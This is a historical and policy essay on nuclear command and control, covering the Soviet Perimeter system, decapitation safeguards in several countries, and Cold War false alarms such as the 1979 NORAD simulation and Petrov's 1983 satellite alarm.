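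How much this matters depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. Press divides specialists into optimists, who think that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost any leader, and pessimists, who think deterrence must work even against an enraged or desperate enemy during a war. Optimists would consider a 49 percent chance of one retaliatory explosion sufficient. Press observes that nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was the exception for decades, but it too has begun building a force more certain to survive.

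The two camps also disagree about arms control. Ford hoped that smaller arsenals would leave an attacker with too few warheads to destroy the command system. Lieber and Press answer that cuts also leave an attacker fewer weapons to find, and that the treaties do not limit conventional missiles, missile defenses or hacking tools, all of which keep improving. They conclude that further reductions could be destabilizing. Ford's point seems stronger for a large country with submarines at sea, because the command system is the weakest part of its deterrent. But any missile a small country gives up may be one of the few that would have survived an attack.

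Horowitz (2026) thinks a country's use of AI will depend largely on how confident it is that it can retaliate after an attack. The more confident it is, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a war escalate at machine speed. If so, a strong country that gets better at tracking a weak one's missiles gives the weak one a reason to automate.

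## How the Soviet Perimeter system worked, and other answers to decapitation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to send a nuclear launch order if its leaders were dead or cut off. As far as outsiders know, no other government has come as close to letting a machine order nuclear retaliation. People on both sides of the argument about automation cite Perimeter as a precedent, so it matters whether software or people would have given the order.

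### Fear of a first strike

In 1972 the Soviet leadership was briefed on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who attended recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when he was asked to push a button, and wanted the defense minister to assure him that it was only an exercise. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) takes this account from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held with former Soviet officers and weapons designers. Nearly all of them had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Brezhnev had a massive stroke in January 1976, and it would have been risky for a command system to depend on him for a good decision within minutes.

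*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes notes of the interviews. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, had been responsible for their control systems. "We were very afraid of the Americans," he told Hines in December 1992. Vitalii Kataev, a defense adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, joined the conversation and said his department had considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night.

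Kataev thought the Pershing II missiles in West Germany could have only one target, the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most of the Soviet missiles. With a published range of about 1,800 kilometers, they could not have reached Moscow either, which is roughly 2,000 kilometers from their bases. But a Soviet planner could hardly rely on an American figure when the government's survival was at risk.

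Geography made the problem worse. American warning radars in Greenland and Britain stand far in front of the targets they protect, but the Soviet Union had no such sites, so its radars detected incoming missiles later. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that this left too little time to make a considered decision based on warning alone. Satellites could independently confirm an attack, but in Podvig's view they did not give leaders more time to decide.

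Korobushin was more confident. He said the radars confirmed an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. On those figures the leaders had

14 min − 13 s − 60 s = 12 min 47 s,

and he thought that was enough even if they took more than ten minutes to decide. The sum leaves out the time needed to assess the alarm and get everyone on a call. It also applies only to missiles from American silos. A missile from a Pershing launcher or a nearby submarine might take about ten minutes for its whole flight, and the leaders could be its first target.

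### Before, during or after the attack

Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, left clear definitions of the Soviet options. He wrote them by hand in a copy of a book on Russian forces, and Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, later published them:

- *Vstrechnyy udar*, a "meeting strike," is launch on warning.
- *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, a "retaliatory-meeting strike," is launch from under attack. The first explosions are the proof that the attack is real.
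- *Otvetnyy udar*, a "retaliatory strike," comes after the country has ridden out the attack.

According to Khromov, the Soviet Union never relied on the meeting strike, and its main option was to ride out the attack.

That choice came out of a dispute among missile designers known as the "small civil war." In the late 1960s, rival design bureaus promoted different missiles and strategies to suit them. A government commission settled the dispute by recommending hardened silos and retaliation after riding out an attack. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of those silos, so the Soviets could expect many of their missiles to survive. Khromov added that riding out an attack was technically easier, because weapons and command links had to survive but did not also have to react quickly while warheads were exploding. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, reportedly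 forbade officials even to discuss launching on warning.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began a large program to make its missiles able to launch during an attack. Engineers hardened the whole missile, from its electronics to its body, so that it could take off after a nearby silo was hit. The SS-18 missile got a black coating that apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said this work cost as much as building the hardened silos had a decade earlier.

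Other witnesses disputed that Moscow was willing to wait. Korobushin said he mainly wanted a system that could launch as soon as it detected American launches, and he believed he had achieved it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their forces could ride out an attack. Even specialists have confused the options. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, called launch on warning the main Soviet option, and Khromov wrote his notes to correct it.

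Korobushin may have been describing what the equipment could do, while Khromov described what the procedure required. Korobushin himself used the term for a retaliatory-meeting strike, which by Khromov's definition has to wait for an explosion. Surikov's account is harder to reconcile with the others. A Soviet planning note from around 1990 counts against it because it mentions only the two options that wait for explosions, and the command procedure would make little sense for leaders who intended to shoot first.

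### Enough missiles to wait

In *A note on mobile missiles in the Kataev archive*, Podvig (2021) translated the planning note on missiles carried by trains and trucks. The note shows how few weapons Soviet planners thought they needed to keep. The Soviet Union then had 24 missiles on trains, each with ten warheads, and 243 on trucks, each with one. Normally about 20 percent of the regiments were on patrol, and in a crisis they would all leave their bases.

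Four trains, each carrying three missiles, shared up to 10,000 kilometers of track with 350 to 370 places to stop. An attacker that didn't know where the trains were would have needed about 360 warheads to hit every stop, and would still have missed any moving train. A full division of 36 missile trucks had 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometers to hide in, an area about the size of Switzerland.

Soviet planners expected only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers to survive an attack, and thought the survivors could hit up to 80 targets in the United States. These figures are roughly consistent, since the mobile launchers carried 483 warheads in total, and 15 percent of that is about 72. If the Soviet Union absorbed an attack before retaliating, mobile missiles would carry out 90 percent of the Rocket Forces' tasks. If it launched while under attack, silo missiles would cover about 70 percent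 of the targets.

The planners wanted to be able to hit 200 targets and expected to reach 150 by 2000. Podvig considers the goal arbitrary and sees no way that threatening 200 targets would deter an attack better than threatening 80. Officials were also thinking of halving the patrols because they feared sabotage and accidents. Halving them would have left enough missiles on patrol to hit about 40 targets if no others survived a surprise attack.

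The fear that sensors could track missile trucks is more than 30 years old. The note predicted that American satellites would make hiding them risky by about 2000, and it proposed silos that could withstand a pressure of 5,000 atmospheres, compared with 100 for the existing ones. In the meantime, the Soviet Union could lose 85 percent of its mobile missiles and still threaten dozens of American targets, if someone could order the remaining missiles to launch.

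### From the alarm to the launch order

Podvig reconstructs the command procedure largely from a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on their command links. Some details come from the 2001 book. In outline, it went like this:

1. Satellites or radars raise an alarm, which the warning system labels "a single target," "a group of targets" or "a massive launch." Duty officers assess it, although the system may send the largest alarms straight up to the General Staff, the military's central headquarters.
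2. The General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call on a secure network. It probably has to include the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, each of whom has a terminal known as a "nuclear suitcase." The general secretary almost certainly cannot order a launch alone.
3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. In peacetime the system is physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command connects the links that would transmit one. It does not order a launch. It also authorizes a reserve command post to give the order later under certain conditions.
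4. The General Staff waits for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Once it has detected them, the leaders can order a launch or decide against it.
5. If the reserve post confirms the explosions and establishes that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone, it can order the launch itself.
6. To send the order, it can fire command missiles, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and the unlocking codes over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can receive the signal and take off without any action by their crews.

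The third step is unusual because it let Soviet leaders respond to an alarm by readying their forces and then waiting for proof. Under launch on warning, leaders would have to make an irreversible decision after the same alarm, while the evidence was still in doubt. Khromov thought the Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, presumably because it could have been an accident.

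Perimeter, the part of this procedure that used command missiles, was one of several backups. The Soviet military also had command posts on aircraft and trains, and it was digging a very deep one, apparently still unfinished in 1997, inside Yamantau Mountain in the Urals.

The Soviets tested the relay on November 13, 1984. American intelligence tracked two missile launches 40 minutes apart, and they looked unremarkable. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russian designers and American officials. The General Staff, working from a mock war room in Leningrad, sent a message authorizing a radio station near Moscow to act on its own. The station sent a launch order to an SS-20 command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile flew within radio range of an SS-18 in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and the SS-18 launched toward a test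 range in Kamchatka.

The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it isn't evidence of who would have made the decision in a war, because the General Staff started the sequence and nobody had attacked Moscow. The 40-minute gap suggests a system for retaliating after an attack, since launching under attack would require the order to get through much faster. But the testers may have had other reasons for the delay.

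### Did software make the decision?

The witnesses contradict one another most sharply about the fifth step. Korobushin told Hines that the system, which he called Dead Hand, would launch all the remaining missiles even if the attack had destroyed every command center and killed every leader. A combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would set it off, with "no need for anyone to push a button." When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin answered that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis.

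Nine months later Surikov told Hines a different story, also recorded in Hines and colleagues. He and his staff had designed the trigger, with sensors for light, radiation and ground shock. The head of his institute and a Central Committee secretary had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, then probably chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized."

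General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the military had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya report that several of the men interviewed said the trigger was in place for use in a crisis. Of the four witnesses they cite, Danilevich and Surikov denied this, so the two who affirmed it seem to have been Korobushin and Kataev.

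Later writers were also divided. Blair described a small team that had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic, which leaves open whether the team could refuse. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders had second thoughts about the fully automatic version and built a semi-automatic one, in which three duty officers in a bunker deep underground would decide whether to launch. The 2001 book mentions another design, in which leaders would start a timer at the first signs of an attack and the command missiles would launch unless somebody stopped it in time. The planners rejected it because they might have been unable to stop the timer.

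Korobushin may have had a motive to exaggerate. He brought up the system when asked about PD-59, President Carter's directive on nuclear targeting. According to published accounts, PD-59 suggested attacking the Soviet leadership early in a war, and Korobushin wanted to explain why that would have been futile. Surikov had no obvious reason to tell an American that his own superiors had rejected his design, but he may not have known about a later version. Hines's record of each conversation is a summary based on notes, so some qualifications may be missing.

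Both men may also have been describing much the same equipment. Every version has sensors that detect nuclear explosions and a device that registers the loss of contact with Moscow. These could be wired either to a transmitter or to a panel in front of three officers. Someone who knew about the sensors and the rockets, but not how they were connected, could honestly have called the system automatic.

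Podvig's reading is the best supported because it draws on Soviet documents as well as memories. These sources suggest that in the 1980s officials discussed switching on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. But Podvig does not know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. If their orders were to launch as soon as every condition was met, they would have had little left to decide.

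If Podvig is right, Perimeter is a poor precedent for automated retaliation. Soviet leaders feared decapitation, would have had little warning of an attack, and had engineers offering them an automatic trigger, but they still kept people in the decision to retaliate.

The order, however, would bypass the people in the missile fields. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an alert order to about 30 command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces. The staff at all but one recognized the mistake and ignored it. This was only an alert order, and a fault is unlikely to produce the codes that a launch order needs. But a silo that takes its orders from a command missile has no crew to notice an error.

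### Would it have helped leaders to wait?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war by mistake less likely because a leader who received a doubtful warning did not have to choose between launching at once and risking the loss of any chance to retaliate. Hoffman described the choice similarly in a radio interview quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, saying that the leader could press a button that meant "I delegate this to somebody else."

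The argument holds if the warning is false, because there would be no explosions and the officers in the bunker would have no grounds to launch. Podvig thinks that in the well-known false alarms of 1983 and 1995, Soviet or Russian leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command, and there is no sign that they did. This also means that no leader has ever used Perimeter to gain time in a real emergency.

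Perimeter reduces the pressure to launch early only as far as leaders trust it to work. A general secretary who thought that the Americans had located the bunker, or that the command missiles might fail, would feel that pressure again. Planners who wanted to save as many silo missiles as possible would also prefer an early launch, because Perimeter protects the launch order but not the missiles. The Soviet Union could accept losing many of them because it was content to retaliate with a small part of its force.

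Delegating the decision also creates a risk. Once the leaders have sent the preliminary command, an accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow might lead to a launch by the reserve post, which could not have happened before. A single bomb in the capital, whether from an accident or from terrorists, could satisfy both remaining conditions by exploding and by killing the leadership. The real protection is that the leaders have not yet sent the command, and they would be most likely to send it in a crisis. Podvig writes that the threshold for sending it is "not prohibitively high," which helps leaders avoid a hasty launch but also makes it easier to expose the country to this risk.

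### A deterrent that few people knew about

Perimeter could discourage an attack on the Soviet leadership only if the attacker knew that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation, but Moscow kept the system secret. Slate recalled the scientist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film Dr. Strangelove, who complains that the "whole point of the doomsday machine" is lost if it is a secret. When Carter signed PD-59 in 1980, American planners were considering attacks on the Soviet command system while the Soviets were working on a way to make such attacks pointless. Blair's account appeared in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

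Moscow had reasons for secrecy, since an enemy that knew about the command missiles would look for them and might try to jam their signals. But Moscow could have announced that a backup existed without revealing its location or frequencies. The officials who wanted to notify the adversary during a crisis evidently understood this.

Podvig doubts that Washington would have believed an announcement about Perimeter. American officials were skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 never to use nuclear weapons first, and they might also have dismissed talk of a doomsday system as propaganda. A demonstration would have been more convincing, and the 1984 test could have served as one if someone in Moscow had explained it.

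Keeping Perimeter secret weakened it as a deterrent, because an American president considering whether to kill the Soviet leadership would not have known the main reason not to try. Soviet leaders could still have relied on it to put off a decision, and it could still have carried out retaliation.

### What Russia has today

General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) reports that the defense ministry's website dates the system's introduction to 1986 and describes it as an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory strike. "Automated" could mean that software decides whether to launch, or only that it transmits the order. The system's other characteristics are unknown. Ryabikhin cites a report that its central component is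 AI software, but calls the report unconfirmed.

Russia is still investing in the system. According to headlines on the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's website, it reportedly tested a command missile called Sirena-M in June 2022 and deployed new command missiles at Yur'ya two months later. We cannot tell from the new missiles who would order them to launch.

Podvig expects the basic procedure to be the same as in Soviet times because the geography has not changed and radars on Russian soil still provide little warning. Russia's published doctrine allows the president to launch on warning, but Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project asked whether Russia now has that option and answered, "we don't really know."

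Automation may have gone further in the warning system. According to Ryabikhin, designers gave the warning satellites a visual channel so that an operator could help assess what they detected, and this channel helped the duty officer dismiss the false alarm of 1983. The designers later removed it, arguing that highly qualified professionals had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and could be swayed by emotion. If that account is correct, a Russian president may have to decide whether to launch based on an assessment that no one at the satellite center can check by eye. That would make waiting for an actual explosion more valuable.

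### American aircraft, rockets and commanders

The United States dealt with the same danger mostly by putting command posts in the air. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force always had at least one aircraft flying with a general on board who could take command if the ground headquarters were lost. From 1967 such aircraft could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio. Their successors wait on the ground, so they must take off and get clear before the warheads arrive. Sending them up on a doubtful warning is a far easier decision than launching missiles, because the aircraft can land again. Korobushin counted the American flying command posts among the reasons Moscow had feared an attack, and said that in 1977 the Soviets had developed a "similar but better" system that could order missile launches.

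From 1963 until 1991, the United States also had command missiles, which could broadcast a launch order over the missile fields. It first used a small space launcher and later used modified Minuteman missiles.

U.S. Minuteman missiles do not launch on their own when their crew stops responding. Some readers thought that the United States had a dead hand too after a 2020 report that crews must answer a computer prompt every six hours. According to The War Zone, if a crew does not respond within ten minutes, the system treats the crew as dead and the missiles start monitoring for a launch order from an aircraft. Someone outside still has to send a valid code to launch them.

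A backup of this kind can be worth as much as a fast launch. Suppose that an attack has destroyed every American silo and that the main links have a 50 percent chance of getting the president's order through. A second, independent route that works 60 percent of the time would raise the overall chance to

1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 80 percent.

On the earlier figures for the American force, that improvement increases expected retaliation slightly more than launching every silo missile in time would.

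These links are useless if nobody is left with the authority to send an order. Under pre-delegation, senior American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. Blair calls this the American version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry" and more people authorized to launch. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed they were still in force. He wanted the president to revoke them.

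Pre-delegation is not much slower than software, because an officer who already has the authority needs no conference call. An officer can also recognize a situation the planners never imagined. But pre-delegation gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and for longer, than the Soviet approach. Soviet leaders would have delegated only once an alarm or a crisis had begun, and only to one or a few command posts.

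### Britain, India and North Korea

Each British prime minister leaves sealed instructions, known as letters of last resort, aboard the country's missile submarines. This arrangement goes furthest in separating the decision about retaliation from the attack. The commander opens the letter only after a series of checks establishes that the British government no longer exists. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

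The prime minister can therefore spend days on a decision that an American president might have to make in minutes, but has to make it without knowing who will attack or how. The letter may even say not to retaliate. The letters deter through uncertainty, because an enemy knows that they exist but not what is in them.

India announced in 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for nuclear retaliation, but it did not say who was in them. An attacker therefore has some reason to doubt that killing the prime minister would prevent retaliation, and cannot learn from the announcement which successors to target.

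North Korea has made the most explicit threat. A law it adopted in September 2022 says that if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces, North Korea will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately," under a preset plan. South Korea had openly prepared to strike the North's leadership in a war, and Kim Jong Un, who has sole command of the weapons under the same law, is an obvious target.

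| Arrangement | Who gives the order after decapitation | What has to happen first | What an attacker would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, according to Podvig | Officers in a reserve command post | Preliminary command, nuclear explosions, loss of the leadership | Almost nothing before 1993 |
| Perimeter, according to Korobushin | An automatic trigger | Activation in a crisis, then nuclear explosions | Almost nothing before 1993 |
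| American pre-delegation | Senior commanders | Loss of contact and signs of nuclear explosions | Not the details |
| British letters | The prime minister, in advance | Checks that the government is gone | That the letters exist, but not what they say |
| North Korean law | Unclear | An attack that endangers the command system | The text of the law |

North Korea avoided the Soviet mistake by publishing its threat, but its trigger is much looser than Perimeter's. The attack does not have to be nuclear and only has to endanger the command system, so a conventional missile that hit a command bunker might be enough. In a war with South Korea and the United States, North Korean commanders would probably lose contact with Pyongyang at times for ordinary reasons, such as jamming or a cut cable.

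The word "automatically" may mean that officers have standing orders to launch, which would be pre-delegation, rather than that a computer would decide. That would be awkward for a leader who insists on sole control, because officers who can launch after his death might also be able to launch before it. North Korea has not described any sensors or command missiles like those the Soviets built. It may get much of the deterrent effect without them, since nobody outside the country can check whether they exist.

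## False alarms and crises: what extra time did

Warning systems have reported nuclear attacks many times, and every known report was wrong. These false alarms are the closest thing to a test of whether people who take time to consider a warning do better than a machine that acts on it immediately. The American alarms are the best documented because two senators investigated them in 1980 and the government has since declassified many of the papers.

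The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, collects data from the warning sensors. In 1980 it sent its analysis to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon war room and a backup in Maryland. When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call. If it still looked like a threat, a second call brought in senior officers, and flying command posts prepared to take off. A third call would bring in the president.

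*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts these calls over the 18 months to June 1980. There were 3,703 routine calls and 147 first-level calls about possible threats to North America. Four warnings reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

Two of those four warnings began with real objects. On October 3, 1979, a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. This led to the 4 a.m. call that Odom found chilling, and the National Security Archive quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes." In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other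 two warnings began inside NORAD's computers.

### November 1979: a simulated attack

On November 9, 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the pattern was unmistakably that of a strike on command centers, bombers and silo missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. Engineers never reproduced the failure exactly.

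During the false alarm of November 9, 1979, ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, the command post without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Bomber crews went to their aircraft. The test data that caused the alarm ran for three minutes. NORAD needed eight minutes from when the data first appeared to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

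The satellites and radars had detected no launches, which cleared the alarm. NORAD officials later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of an error almost from the start. Their suspicion may have helped, but they could also check it against the sensors. The warning system was good enough in this case to show that American missiles were not under attack, though Odom had complained a month earlier that it was not good enough to confirm a real attack on them.

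Eight minutes would have been too long for some launch plans. Suppose the screens had shown missiles from submarines near the coast, with a flight time of 15 minutes. On Blair's figures, a president who let NORAD finish checking would have had

15 − 3 − 8 − 0.5 − 5 = −1.5 minutes

to decide. To save the silo missiles, the president would have had to act on the false data. Against ICBMs with a half-hour flight, 13.5 minutes would have remained.

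Nobody came close to ordering a launch. Hart even asked why no one had told the president or the secretary of defense. Moscow took the alarm more seriously, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was turned down for lack of money. It got a separate test site after the alarm, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

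### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On May 28 the screens at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody called a conference. The alarm of June 3 lasted much longer. A reconstruction on Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), gives this sequence:

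| Time (a.m.) | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | SAC apparently phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing |
| 2:27 | | SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28–2:29 | SAC: screen cleared | NORAD gave the all-clear; crews shut down engines but stayed aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
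| 2:39–2:40 | Pentagon: soon afterwards, 220 ICBMs that had "already impacted" | The Pentagon called a first-level conference; NORAD judged the data false |
| 2:49 | | The Pentagon called a second-level conference |
| 2:51 | | The Pacific Command's flying command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally reported no threat |
| 2:57–2:58 | | The conference and SAC's alert ended |

Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD. Brzezinski (1980) passed the secretary of defense a fact sheet, which also noted that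 the directly connected sensors had given strong signs of an error.

The alarm nevertheless lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the second-level conference was held to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reconstruction calls this explanation "way too generous." Officers had to work through checklists that didn't cover a nonsensical display. They exercised little further judgment in the last 18 minutes, and the prolonged alarm led to an aircraft taking off.

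Three days later, NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault when SAC's screens showed 2,000 ICBMs. SAC again had its crews start their engines. After three and a half minutes, NORAD formally reported that there was no threat, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had prevented any irrevocable step. Secretary of Defense Brown assured Carter that "human safeguards" would always prevent one. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose study the 2012 Archive account summarizes, thought officials might have sent the bombers up if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond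 with their own, a defense official answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

This episode is also the best evidence for software. A program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data could have dismissed the alarm in a second. But someone has to think of the comparison first, and SAC's duty officer received instructions only after June 1980 to make it, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A program written by the same planners a year earlier might have left out the comparison too.

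NORAD also changed the format of its test messages and gave its officers a screen showing what they were sending out. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* later found that false events were still occurring.

The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The 2012 Archive account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:25 a.m. and Odom wrote that he had listened in on the conference. But the story is hard to reconcile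 with a timeline in which NORAD gave the all-clear after three minutes. If the story is accurate, a short wait for confirmation kept the president from receiving a false report of an all-out attack and advice to retaliate.

### September 1983: a satellite and a doubtful officer

*Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) repeats the usual account of the 1983 Soviet false alarm, in which one skeptical officer prevented a nuclear launch. Podvig agrees that the officer judged the alarm correctly but doubts that a launch was near.

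On the night of September 26, a computer processing satellite data reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The system automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the satellite picture did not confirm a launch, so Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

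He had other reasons to doubt the warning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to involve more than a few missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known to make mistakes. Investigators later found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Soviet radars provided another check after Petrov. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the radars should have been able to detect them for roughly the second half of the flight. Podvig (2006) estimates in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that Russia could get confirmation from a second type of sensor 15 to 17 minutes before an American missile landed, or in some cases only ten. If Petrov had passed the alarm on as real, the General Staff would soon have had to explain why no missiles had appeared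 on radar.

Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff was thinking of acting on the alarm. It had received other alarms fairly regularly, and Soviet procedure was in any case to wait for nuclear explosions before acting. This is a strong argument against the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war. The lesson of the case is instead that the procedure protected Soviet leaders more than Petrov's intuition did.

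The alarm was still unusual enough for a high-level commission to investigate it and report to the defense minister. A declassified American report, quoted by The World, concluded that the United States may have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year. Two months after the alarm, the Soviets put strategic forces on alert during a war scare. If the false alarm had come then, Petrov would have had less reason to think an attack unlikely.

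Each alarm had a feature that showed it was false. In November 1979 the attack looked realistic, but the sensors had detected nothing. In 1983 a sensor did report missiles, but too few for a realistic attack. If a faulty sensor had reported 1,400 missiles in a plausible pattern, the alarm would have been much harder to dismiss, and the officers would have needed another type of sensor to contradict it.

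### January 1995: a research rocket

On January 25, 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometers on a course towards the North Pole, and a Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. By all indications the warning system raised an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command center in Moscow. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had previously launched from the site.

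The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to talk to his military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials showed Yeltsin how the terminal worked a day after the launch. It is not clear what the officers checked or how long they took. Even if Yeltsin did use the terminal, he could have sent no more than the preliminary command.

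An earlier, less famous case is more informative about time. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its main computer in training mode without telling anyone, while showing the site to a visiting party official. The computer simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The army's command center canceled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. On American timing, a country intent on launching before they landed would have had about two minutes left to decide. The Soviets did not start their launch procedure then or in March 1979, when a radar crew's computer treated calibration data from an American missile as real.

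Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argued that the decay of Russia's warning network was less dangerous than it looked, because the military had never relied on it to launch. His argument is less reassuring now that Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" about an attack. Podvig thinks a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. Russia's equipment may not have kept up with its doctrine. A December 2025 headline in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* described the warning satellites as "not in good shape."

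### What nine safe endings can prove

These alarms all ended safely, but if one had not, there might be nobody left to study it. The American and Soviet cases above include nine alarms that reached senior officers or set off an alert. Even if each had carried a 28 percent chance of a mistaken launch, all nine would still have ended safely about one time in 20, so the number of safe endings can't rule out a high risk per alarm. Podvig's kind of evidence is better because it concerns what people did. There is no reliable evidence that anyone began to prepare a launch order in any of the nine.

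The alarms were also all false, so the right response was always to dismiss them. An officer who dismissed every warning without checking it would have as good a record as Petrov. These cases therefore don't show whether careful people would recognize a real attack in time. Hart and Goldwater worried about this, and asked whether the American crews could have handled a real attack that came just after a burst of false data. Failing to recognize an attack in time would be less dangerous for a country whose submarines can retaliate later than for a country that would lose most of its weapons.

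### Cuba: days instead of minutes

Leaders had far more time in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and we can follow how they used it because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. On October 16 he learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba.

That morning he and his advisers talked mostly about bombing. They considered a strike on the missiles alone, a wider strike that included airfields and air defenses, and an invasion. Towards the end of the meeting Kennedy said that the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles, but he left open how much else to attack. In the evening Defense Secretary McNamara described a middle course, a blockade to keep more offensive weapons out of Cuba while surveillance continued.

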